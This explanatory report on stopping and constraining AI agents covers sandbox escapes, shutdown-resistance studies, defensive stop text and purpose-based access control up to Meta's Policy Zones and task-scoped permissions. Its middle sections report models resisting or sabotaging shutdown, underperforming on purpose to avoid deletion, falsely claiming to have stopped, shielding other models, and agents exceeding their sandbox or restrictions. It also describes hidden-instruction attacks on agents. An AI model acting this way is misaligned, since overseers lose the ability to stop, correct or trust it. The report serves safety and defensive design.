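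It also can't show how people would have responded to the page. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, much earlier than the hypothetical alert would have, and the run continued. The prediction that an alert would have prevented the breach depends on the new rule for pausing at least as much as on the new monitors.

Outside researchers have so far tested only the older monitoring system, as it stood up to 21 July. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research found previously unknown weaknesses in it.

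A real incident under the new rules would be a better test than a reconstruction, and one may already have happened. Ruiz reported in *Did OpenAI lose control?*, a newsletter item of 28 September, that OpenAI had paused training a second time after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government sites. The most useful figure would be the time between that escape and the pause.

### Anthropic's false police tip

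When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic saw no need for one, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

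In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Part of that delay may have come after Anthropic found the tip.

Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal. A single false tip is far less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it may be harder to detect. OpenAI's agents scanned networks, crashed a server and used credentials in unusual ways, all of which ordinary security tools can pick up. Submitting a web form looks like normal browsing, so a monitor would have to detect that the form went to a real police force and that its contents were invented.

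Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As long as the block holds, this protects outside websites even when nobody notices that an agent has gone wrong. OpenAI's sandbox was also meant to keep agents off the open internet, but the agents found a way through it.

### False alarms and delay

A company could shorten the delay by letting monitors stop agents without waiting for a person, but the monitors would also stop some agents that are doing nothing wrong.

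Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and one of them goes dangerously wrong. Its monitor flags that task, along with 1% of the harmless ones. Staff receive about 101 alerts, only one of which is real, and need 30 minutes to check each. That is about 50 hours of work a day, enough to occupy two people around the clock. The laboratory has three main options:

| Policy | Cost of false alarms | Time the dangerous task keeps running after the first suspicious sign |
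|---|---|---|
| Check first, then pause | 50 staff hours | At least 30 minutes, and longer if alerts are queuing |
| Pause automatically, then check | 50 staff hours and 50 hours of paused tasks | Almost none |
| Wait for stronger evidence, with a tenth of the false alarms, then check | 5 staff hours | Perhaps three and a half hours |

The third policy spares the staff, who may start to dismiss every alarm if they see a hundred false ones for every real one. But the delay matters with fast agents. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. A delay of three and a half hours would be more than a quarter of that time.

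For research evaluations, the automatic pause looks like the best choice. The 50 paused hours are spread over 100 tasks, so each task loses half an hour and can then continue. OpenAI takes this approach with models that work on long tasks. Its monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who resumes the work if the alarm was false.

The shop has more to lose from a false alarm, because a badly timed pause could lead to a double refund. The monitor could block outgoing email automatically, since a delayed email rarely does much harm, and a person could decide whether to stop the whole agent. An automatic pause of the whole agent would be safer if it waited until any payment in progress had reached the order record.

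## Experiments on whether models accept a shutdown

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. This requires no gateway or list of credentials, but it works only if the model complies. OpenAI's staff ended the July test runs from outside, so the incident did not show whether the agents would have obeyed an order. Researchers have studied that question with a mathematical game and experiments on real models.

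### The off-switch game

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it usually can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, once someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine would still have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and U may be negative. A shutdown is worth 0. The robot moves first and can:

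- act without asking, which bypasses the human
- propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch
- switch itself off.

The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure of U. The human knows U and allows the action only if it does no harm. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the full value of a good action and 0 instead of the loss from a bad one. Its gain over the better of the other two options is the smaller of these amounts:

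- the probability that U is positive, times the average benefit in that case
- the probability that U is negative, times the average loss in that case.

The gain is never below zero, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

Suppose the refund agent notices that many kettles from one batch have broken. It could refund every buyer without waiting for complaints. It estimates an 80% chance that the shop would want this and the refunds would be worth €400 to it, and a 20% chance that they would cost the shop €1,000.

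| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Refund everyone without asking | 0.8 × €400 − 0.2 × €1,000 = €120 |
| Switch itself off | €0 |
| Ask the manager and wait | 0.8 × €400 + 0.2 × €0 = €320 |

Waiting is worth €200 more than acting, which is exactly the expected loss that the manager's veto prevents.

### What the result depends on

Waiting for the manager is the agent's best option only if the manager decides well enough. If the manager makes the wrong choice at random, waiting remains best up to an error rate of about 38%. But if the agent is 99% sure that the shop wants the refunds, bypassing the manager is better once the error rate exceeds about 2.5%. An agent that is completely certain has a reason to bypass anyone who ever makes mistakes. Sometimes that is the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which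 should not offer the toddler an off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch. But designers can't simply make an agent as uncertain as possible. A refund agent with no idea what the shop wants, for example, would be safe to switch off but nearly useless.

An assistant that is trying to help a perfectly rational user can still do best by sometimes bypassing the user, if the user lacks information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. Code for the old version fails harmlessly on the new one, but code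 for the new version crashes a computer running the old one. The assistant does best by running old-version code without asking and asking only about new-version code, which has an expected value of 1.75, compared with 1 if it always asks. Giving the human more information can even make the assistant defer less.

The original result also assumes that asking the human carries no penalty, that there is only one decision, and that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Most importantly, it assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the human. Developers don't build today's language models to that specification, so the theorem can't predict how they will behave. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents in practice normally have settled goals.

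### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiments. It asked each model to solve simple maths problems on a computer where it could run commands. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. The model could access the shutdown program, and Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model got around the shutdown.

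In the first tests, in 2025, Palisade ran each model 100 times with an instruction to allow the shutdown. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that OpenAI's codex-mini resisted in 12 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models always complied. According to Neowin, all three OpenAI models resisted more often without the instruction, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted in 3 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.

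People often cite a much higher figure, 79 out of 100. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, for example, repeats it from a Berkeley risk-management guide without naming the model or the condition. The figure is almost certainly o3's result without the instruction to allow shutdown, since no model exceeded 12 with that instruction. It is a misleading measure of disobedience because these runs included an order to finish the problems but no order to accept a shutdown.

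Palisade later tested 13 models, with 1,000 runs per condition. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to allow it. When Palisade put that instruction in the user's message, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Clarifying that the shutdown mattered more than the unfinished task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and giving the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered it to 2%.

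Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports the opposite for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The difference probably comes from where Palisade put the instruction. Palisade also tried putting it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and models resisted more. This matters to companies because they would normally put such a rule there.

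### Whether a wish to survive explains the results

The main objection is that the models had two conflicting orders and chose the wrong one. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this by rebuilding the task for Gemini 2.5 Pro and running each version 1,000 times. Its standard for compliance was stricter than Palisade's. The model had to request the next problem immediately, so even trying to save its answers first counted as a failure.

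| Instructions and situation | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown notice | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one after its deletion | 100% |
| No special priority, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

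The last two rows are good evidence against a strong wish to survive. A model with such a wish should have resisted most when it faced deletion, and finishing the maths problems should have made little difference. With the clearer wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each. The training organisation BlueDot published a one-week replication in which o4-mini resisted in 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with DeepMind's. Palisade had measured 23.4% for the same model and condition, which is compatible with BlueDot's result given the small number of runs.

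Even 1,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a true failure rate of about 0.3%. DeepMind also found signs that Gemini mistook the notice for part of a puzzle. In a third of the failures that occurred without the advance instruction, its reasoning mentioned that the notice might be the real challenge.

A commenter on DeepMind's write-up replied that the results fit the old argument about shutdown, because the models worked out that a shutdown would obstruct their task and clear instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a more capable agent might find. Palisade similarly thinks reinforcement learning probably taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions.

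The two sides therefore disagree more about future models than about these experiments. The reason an agent resists shutdown matters to an operator mainly because it suggests a remedy. An agent that keeps running to finish its refunds does the same damage as one that keeps running to survive, but better instructions are more likely to stop the first.

### Results on models of 2026

Newer tests cover many more situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents working on programming tasks, and tested seven models 63,000 times in total. The model could ask a separate program to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature. Models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks.

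The signature check made a large difference. The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For the last column, the researchers hid a stop request in a file or query result that the agent read, so the correct response was to keep working.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly stopped by a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
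| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When shutdown orders are unsigned, a model that readily obeys its operator is often easy for a stranger to stop. An attacker could halt the shop's refund agent by writing a fake emergency order in a complaint. The caution behind Fable 5's seemingly poor 23% also led it to ignore nearly all the hidden requests.

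Some models kept working even after the check confirmed the signature, and in many of their replies they gave priority to the unfinished task. When one request warned that the agent had used 95% of its computing budget and must stop, Kimi K3 took this as a reason to finish quickly.

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which a simulated human lets an agent make a decision about itself. The agent might have to shut itself down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The researchers counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse any of these outcomes as self-preservation, whatever the motive. Self-preservation occurred in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 61%, but in 43% of those episodes it handed the decision back to the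 human, which many operators would welcome.

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always obeyed a signed order to stop, but often protected itself in tests that left the decision to it. An operator who wants an agent to stop is therefore better off ordering it to than asking it to decide.

SurvAIval also weakens the claim that conflicting instructions fully explain why models resist shutdown. In one test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. Self-preservation blocked the required outcome in 24% of episodes when agents faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when they faced a restriction instead. But agents also protected things other than themselves. They resisted a cost cut in 51% of episodes when it would remove the agent, and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool. Both motives seem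 to exist, in proportions that vary by model and situation.

These percentages show that failures are more varied than one maths test suggested, but they can't be compared directly with Palisade's to tell whether models have become more or less obedient since 2025. Some evidence also comes from real work. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal research assistant had read in a chat that an update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart, but instead saved notes for a handover and warned the researchers. After they gave it a missing key, it moved itself to the new system. An OpenAI safety researcher did not consider this misaligned, but said that such preparations could make other incidents worse.

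### Stopping someone else's agent with text

A hidden stop request is an attack when it targets the shop's own agent, but the shop could also use one to defend itself against somebody else's agent. Suppose a stranger's agent is collecting customers' names and addresses from the shop's website. The shop can't end the agent's process or revoke its access to a model, but it can put a stop request on a page that the agent will read.

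In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) built a benchmark called KillBench to test whether models accept a shutdown. They gave web agents 550 harmful requests covering eight kinds of misuse, such as collecting personal data or scanning a site for weaknesses. The defensive text appeared on the second page each agent visited. The agents ran on Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and a version of Qwen without its safety training.

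The halt rates below leave out runs in which the model refused the request before it saw the text. The last column comes from a separate test of GPT-5.2 on 250 harmless tasks.

| Text on the page | Harmful agents halted at once | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| A direct command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A computer-optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |
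| AutoGuard, a text chosen by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |

AutoGuard did best against a Grok 4.3 agent that could also view images, halting it in 98.1% of runs. But averaged over all the texts, the halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and only 8.9% for Gemma 4. An attacker can also use the system prompt to tell the agent to ignore stop signals on web pages, which reduced AutoGuard's rate to 16.4% and the direct command's to 7.7%. The legal warning halted the Qwen model without safety training in just 0.2% of runs.

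The harm to innocent agents is an even bigger obstacle. A direct command would block nearly every customer who sent an AI agent to buy a kettle. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where misuse is concentrated, such as on payment or bulk-export pages. That would reduce the harm, but the text would still affect customers' and thieves' agents alike.

Halt rates would probably be lower in real use, because KillBench guaranteed that every agent saw the text. A real agent might skip the page or drop that part of it. KillBench also ran each combination only once, tested only web agents, and measured whether the agent halted, not whether it had done harm. Better protection against hidden instructions would also make this kind of kill switch less effective.

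### What changes when the stop is outside the model

If the shop's order service rejects a revoked credential, the stop works whether or not the model would have obeyed a request to stop, so Qwen's 11.7% failure rate and the dispute over survival instincts don't affect it. But the agent must not be able to undo the stop. In Palisade's tests, the shutdown program was on a machine that the model could control. The refund agent should therefore have no permission to issue credentials, edit the list of blocked agents or start new copies of itself.

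Compliance still helps the agent finish in an orderly way. The shop could tell the agent to complete any payment in progress, record it and stop, then revoke its credentials after 30 seconds whether or not it has replied. The experiments suggest that the shop should state that the order overrides the task, explain how to comply, and let the agent verify the sender. If the agent is already leaking data, the shop should revoke its credentials without sending the request first.

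The shop shouldn't accept the agent's word that it has stopped. In 35% of SurvAIval's self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it.

It also helps if the agent stops unless someone acts to keep it running. When SurvAIval's agents had to carry out the required step themselves, they blocked it in 82% of self-preservation cases. When the step was already scheduled, they blocked it in fewer than half, although they tried slightly more often. Credentials that expire after ten minutes work on this principle, if the agent can't renew them itself.

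A company that lets one AI system shut down another still depends on an AI system's compliance, in this case the supervisor's. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. In SurvAIval, agents asked to shut down a related agent, such as a copy of the same model, intervened directly in 70% of the cases that counted as self-preservation. The supervisor can still report a problem, but ordinary software should carry out the shutdown.

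The shop doesn't control the model behind a stranger's agent or the agent's credentials, but it controls its own server. It can require a login, limit how many records each account may open, and reject requests beyond that limit. These measures work even if an agent ignores all the text on the page, and they still let a customer's agent buy one kettle.

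## Purpose limits on personal data: Meta's system and its predecessors

Purpose binding is meant to control what an agent does with the records it opens, which a limit on the number of records doesn't do. It began with personal data, long before companies had AI agents. The rule came from privacy law, and database researchers worked out how software could check that it was followed. Meta has since built such checks into much of its data infrastructure.

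### The rule in European law

In 1973 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, resolved that companies should not use stored personal information for new purposes without proper authorisation. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the EU's advisory body on data protection, the Article 29 Working Party, traces the modern principle to this and similar texts.

The current rule, Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Further processing for scientific research, statistics or archiving in the public interest counts as compatible if the company applies suitable safeguards.

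A new purpose can therefore be lawful. If the company has neither the person's consent nor a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) tells it to consider, among other things:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could mean for the person
- whether safeguards such as encryption are in place.

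If the shop uses delivery addresses to warn customers about a dangerous kettle, the new use is probably compatible with the original purpose, because the warning is closely linked to the sale and protects the customer. Selling the same addresses to an insurer that wants to know whose appliances break would probably be incompatible.

The five factors have no weights and no threshold, so a person has to judge whether a reuse is compatible before software can enforce that decision. The judgement can be difficult even for routine engineering. In *Case C-77/21* (2022), a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about a company that had copied personal data into a second database for testing and fixing errors. British law now lists several reuses that automatically count as compatible, according to *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the ICO, the UK regulator.

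### Databases that ask for a purpose

Ordinary access control depends on who is asking and what they want to read. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that a database should also require a reason for each request. The name comes from the Hippocratic oath, in which doctors promise confidentiality.

Their example is an online bookseller with two customers. Alice agrees to the use of her data only for her purchase. Bob also agrees to registration and book recommendations. The database stores these purposes with each customer's records, and every query has to state a purpose. It then goes through three checks:

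1. Before the query runs, the database checks that this user may read these columns for the stated purpose.
2. While the query runs, the database hides the records of customers who haven't agreed to that purpose.
3. Before the user sees the results, a detector compares the query with the usual pattern for that user and purpose.

A query for "recommendations" would return Bob's books but not Alice's. The purposes also determine how long the bookseller keeps the data. It deletes Alice's order after a month but keeps Bob's for ten years, because recommendations have a longer retention period. Agrawal and colleagues offered this design as a first sketch with many open problems.

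Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, later made the matching rule more exact. They arranged purposes in a tree, in which each purpose includes everything below it:

- General purpose
  - Administration
    - Profiling
    - Analysis
  - Purchase
  - Shipping
  - Marketing
    - Direct marketing (by email or phone)
    - Third-party marketing (by email or post)

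Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. The database starts with the allowed purposes and everything below them, then removes the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. A request passes if its stated purpose is among those that remain.

Suppose a customer buying a kettle accepts any use of their data except third-party marketing. The shop marks the customer's name with "general purpose" as allowed and "third-party marketing" as prohibited. An employee who requests the name for administration gets it, because administration is below "general purpose" in the purpose hierarchy and is neither above nor below "third-party marketing".

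A colleague then submits `SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`, and the database rejects the query. Marketing includes third-party marketing, which is prohibited, so approving the query would approve that use too. If the colleague changes the purpose to "direct marketing", the query passes.

The shop can attach purposes to a whole table, a column, a row or a single value, so two customers in the same table can make different choices. But Byun and Li deliberately left out what happens to data after a query. If the employee copies the names into a new table that has no purposes attached, the original restrictions don't apply to the copies. Meta built its system mainly to solve this problem.

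### How Meta finds and labels data

Meta calls its system Privacy Aware Infrastructure, and Policy Zones is the part that enforces purpose limits. Nearly all public information about how they work comes from Meta's own engineers. It is detailed, but the claims of success are the company's own.

Meta used to rely on access lists and on checks that developers wrote into individual programs. Meta (2024) explains that these controls needed frequent audits as the code changed, and that access lists worked only if the company physically separated data for different purposes. This approach became unworkable once a single privacy requirement affected dozens of systems.

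Meta had to know what data it held before it could replace those checks. Meta (2025) gives the example of Facebook Dating, where users can enter their religion to find a match. A developer describes the structure of a dating profile in a standard format and labels the religion field as data about faith. Software also samples stored data and predicts what each field means. Developers review the predictions, but Meta can apply a label automatically when the prediction's confidence level is high enough. The standard format covers more than 100 million data structures in over 100 systems.

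A field's name or contents can be misleading. A long number could be a time or a user's identifier, and a field called "age" could contain a person's age or the time before a temporary file expires. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) describes a newer classifier that also examines the code that uses the field, where the data came from and which team owns it. Fixed rules settle about 85% of cases in milliseconds, and a language model handles the rest, using roughly 400 times as much computation.

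If that ratio applies to each case, the language model accounts for about 99% of the classifier's computing. Meta therefore turns the model's reliable patterns into fixed rules, and a person must approve any rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data.

### How the label follows the data

Meta then traces where labelled data goes, partly by comparing what enters a program with what comes out. Meta (2025) illustrates this with religion data:

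| Data that enters | Data that comes out | Confidence that one came from the other |
|---|---|---|
| "Atheist" | "Atheist" | High |
| "Buddhist" | A longer record that contains "Buddhist" | High |
| "Catholic" and "Christian" | The number 2 | Low |

In the last row, the program counted the entries, so the output no longer resembles the input. Such pairs go to human reviewers, along with many whose input and output have no real connection.

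This tracing shows engineers where to install Policy Zones, which check flows as they happen. Their basic rule is that new data must be at least as restricted as the data it came from. Meta (2025) explains how this works for messaging data such as delivery times, which has the label `MESSAGING_DATA`. Suppose an engineer writes a job that counts how many messages each user sends per day:

1. The job submits a database query that reads the labelled table and writes the counts to a new one.
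2. A parser works out which tables the query reads and writes.
3. A policy service checks that the label allows the job's purpose and that the new table has the same label.
4. If both checks succeed, the service issues a cryptographically signed token.
5. The data warehouse checks the token before it lets the job read the data.

If the new table has no label, the job fails and the engineer sees an error message with possible fixes. If the purpose is allowed, the engineer can label the new table; otherwise, the flow has to stop. The engineer can also ask to reclassify the flow, which requires showing that the restricted data doesn't reach the output, for example because a privacy-preserving calculation has removed it.

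Ordinary program code needs a different method, because data passes between functions without a database query. Meta's example is "banana data", which may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. When a developer labels a web request that loads this data, the label covers every function the request calls. Policy Zones might then flag two logs that receive banana data. The developer labels one log and stops sending banana data to the other. If someone later adds a third, unlabelled log, Policy Zones block banana data from being written to it.

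### Moving existing systems over

Switching on these checks all at once would have broken many working programs. Meta starts each new requirement in a logging mode, which reports violations while engineers fix them. A tool simulates the effect of a new label and identifies the data flows that would fail. Blocking begins after engineers have dealt with the violations, so a system in logging mode doesn't enforce the limit.

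Meta says that meeting a complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers, and that cataloguing and labelling the data took thousands of engineers several years. It does not report how much this cost. The checks used too much computing power at first, until redesigns made them ten times as efficient.

*Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists three early ideas that the company had to redesign: passing policies automatically from one service to the next, using a single policy for every privacy requirement, and checking all access to data stores at one central point. Meta also gave up a more expressive rule language because engineers couldn't understand why the software had blocked their work. It now uses simple labels and handles the subtleties through reclassification. That makes the system easier to use, but it moves many difficult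 decisions into the process for granting exceptions.

By 2025 Policy Zones controlled access to millions of datasets and analysed tens of millions of data flows a day. In *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, Jha and Aydin describe the map of these flows as a graph with billions of connections. The shop, with only a few dozen tables, could probably label them by hand.

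Microsoft and LinkedIn are working on the same problem. The programme for IAPP's *Automating Purpose Limitation with Meta, Microsoft, and LinkedIn* (2025), a privacy conference session, lists a system from each of the three companies. But there is no standard method yet. Kirti, in *Approaches and Challenges to Purpose Limitation across Diverse Data Uses*, a Meta talk, calls the translation of purpose limits into code "not yet a well defined concept in the industry".

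### Purposes that exclude very little

A purpose check protects nobody if the allowed purpose is too broad, even when the check works correctly. Under Byun and Li's rule, if the shop allows "general purpose" for a customer's address and prohibits nothing, the database will grant a request for any purpose in the tree, including third-party marketing, and its logs will show full compliance.

Real purposes are rarely that broad, but some come close. Meta processes messaging data to detect abuse, protect users from harm and support "product performance improvement". Detecting abuse is fairly specific, but many projects could improve a product's performance. The protection the label gives users depends on its list of allowed purposes, which Meta keeps in an internal configuration.

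The law requires purposes to be specific, but software can't judge whether they are specific enough. The Article 29 Working Party noted that the principle's wording is very open-ended and that EU countries had applied it differently. The shop can reduce the problem by writing purposes that clearly rule something out. "Process this customer's refund" excludes marketing, while "improve customer service" might not.

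### Requests that state a false purpose

*Hippocratic Databases* describes a bookseller with a dishonest customer service employee, Mallory. Mallory first tries to read credit card details, giving "purchase" as the purpose, and the database blocks the query because only the payment application may read them. Mallory then asks for the email addresses of all registered customers. This query passes both access checks because customer service staff often need email addresses to answer questions about orders.

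Only the detector can stop Mallory. Customer service normally looks up customers with open orders and reads fewer than 1,000 records a day, so a query for every address looks suspicious. The same limit would catch the shop's refund agent after 200 seconds if it exported five records a second. But a patient thief could stay below the limit and take only the records of customers with open orders.

Byun and Li acknowledge that relying on users to state their own purpose "requires complete trust", so they check whether the user's role permits the stated purpose. A company could, for example, let only the staff responsible for service updates state that purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. This would stop an employee from another department, but not a member of that team who states the permitted purpose and then uses the addresses for something else.

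A company could also assign a fixed purpose to each program. This works well for a program with one narrow task, such as printing shipping labels, but not for one that does many things. Meta does something similar for AI training by linking each job to a "model type" that represents a business purpose. However, engineers can override the label the software infers for a job. Meta restricts who may create, attach or remove labels, but if someone registered an advertising model as a spam filter, the automatic check might well approve it.

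An AI agent makes false purposes more likely because an attacker doesn't need to corrupt an employee. An instruction hidden in a complaint could cause the refund agent to give "refund" as the purpose of every request. The purpose should therefore come from software the agent can't influence, such as the ticketing system that opened the case. A company can go further by generating permissions for each task. Even when the purpose is true, checking each request separately can't fully control what the agent does with the data it receives.

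### Missing and mistaken labels

Policy Zones can't protect data that hasn't been labelled as sensitive. If 100 of a company's 10,000 data fields are sensitive, a classifier that marks all 10,000 as harmless is 99% accurate but finds none of the sensitive ones. Meta found a milder version of this problem in one of its own classifiers, which had high overall accuracy but missed many examples of a rare sensitive category. Meta now also measures what share of each category its classifiers find.

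One missing label can leave many datasets unprotected. If the original table has no label, Policy Zones have no restriction to pass on to its copies. A mistaken reclassification also leaves everything downstream of it unprotected. But labelling everything as a precaution would cause what Meta calls "label creep", in which data picks up a restriction merely from contact with restricted data, and legitimate jobs start to fail.

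Some code is also too opaque for the software to trace, especially when engineers process data in a general programming language instead of a database query. For now, Meta keeps such data physically separate, as it did before Policy Zones. Systems that don't yet support Policy Zones still use the old checks. As with the gate for agents' side effects, the protection depends on complete mediation, which Meta acknowledges it hasn't fully achieved.

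It is hard to tell how large these gaps are, because Meta's engineering posts give the number of flows that Policy Zones check but not how many forbidden flows get through or how much sensitive data has no label. Meta says that a separate team compared its classification method with three alternatives and independently chose it. That team apparently also works at Meta, so the comparison is useful evidence about the engineering but does not replace an outside audit.

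### Data absorbed into a trained model

Meta has extended the system to generative AI. Its *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) uses the company's AI glasses as the example. A wearer can look at a building and ask what it is. Meta traces the resulting data through its web servers and data warehouse, into requests to language models, and into any training job that uses it. The record of each request includes the model version, the input and the output.

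A training job can start only if every dataset it uses is permitted for the job's purpose. The trained model inherits a label from its data. A spam filter trained on messaging data, for example, has the messaging label, and so do the intermediate files from its training. The software checks the job as a whole, not each record.

A check makes sense here because the decision is hard to reverse after training. If Meta later finds that a dataset had the wrong label, it can correct the label in minutes, but the model will still contain whatever it learned from that data. The company would have to stop using the model or train it again. Withdrawn consent raises a similar problem. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so the training may remain lawful even though the person no longer agrees to it. That doesn't settle whether the company may keep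 using the model.

Inherited labels also suit narrow models better than general ones. Suppose a company trains a model on three datasets. One may be used for safety and customer support, another for safety and advertising, and the third only for safety. If all three limits apply to the model, the company can use it only for safety. That is fine for a spam filter, but a general assistant learns from far more datasets and has to answer almost any question. The company would have to either leave out much of the data or label it with a purpose as broad as "answering users' questions", which would exclude very little.

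## Limiting an agent's permissions to its current task

A company that grants permissions before it knows what the work will be can't easily avoid broad purposes. The shop set up its refund agent's credentials months before anyone asked about order 1042. Because any of these powers might be needed in some case, the agent can read every order, refund any payment and email any customer, even though a single refund needs only one order, one payment and one email address.

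The shop could instead give the agent a new permission for each task and let it expire afterwards. Most companies in EMA's survey didn't limit even new agents to the access their task required.

Excess permissions are riskier for an agent than for an employee. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person normally opens one record and chooses what to take from it. An agent with the same credential can read every record the credential gives it access to, and an instruction hidden in one of them can steer what the agent does next.

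### Refunding order 1042

Suppose order 1042 was a kettle that cost €40. A member of staff reads the customer's complaint and tells the agent, "Refund order 1042." The complaint also contains a hidden instruction to refund order 1043. Task-limited permissions would usually work like this:

1. The permission software reads the request. It takes instructions only from the member of staff and treats the complaint as information.
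2. It derives the actions that the request calls for: reading order 1042, refunding up to €40 on it, and emailing the customer who placed it.
3. It issues a permission that covers only these actions.
4. A checking program compares each tool call with the permission before the tool acts.
5. The permission expires. The refund can happen only once, and anything the agent hasn't used lapses after ten minutes.

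| The agent's call | Result |
|---|---|
| Read order 1042 | Allowed |
| Refund €40 on order 1043 | Refused: wrong order |
| Refund €140 on order 1042 | Refused: more than the customer paid |
| Refund €40 on order 1042 | Allowed |
| Refund €40 on order 1042 again | Refused: the first refund used up the permission |

The agent's standing credentials would have allowed all five calls.

The actions a task needs depend on how the agent plans to do it. The agent could check order 1042 against the refund rules, or it could read the customer's whole purchase history first. Software that derives permissions from the second plan will treat the whole history as necessary. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), therefore recommends comparing plans before granting any permissions.

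Limits can also disappear when software turns them into a credential. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send a summary to Alice, but the resulting credential permits the agent to send mail without restricting the recipient. The mail service checks the credential correctly and still accepts a message to Bob.

### Who decides the purpose

Three designs from 2026 limit an agent's permissions in different ways. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes turning the user's request into a certificate that can only narrow the agent's existing rights. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents IntentCap, in which a language model drafts short-lived permissions and a fixed program checks them. Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda Data built Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE),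 which checks the traffic between the agent and a service against limits set by the data's owner.

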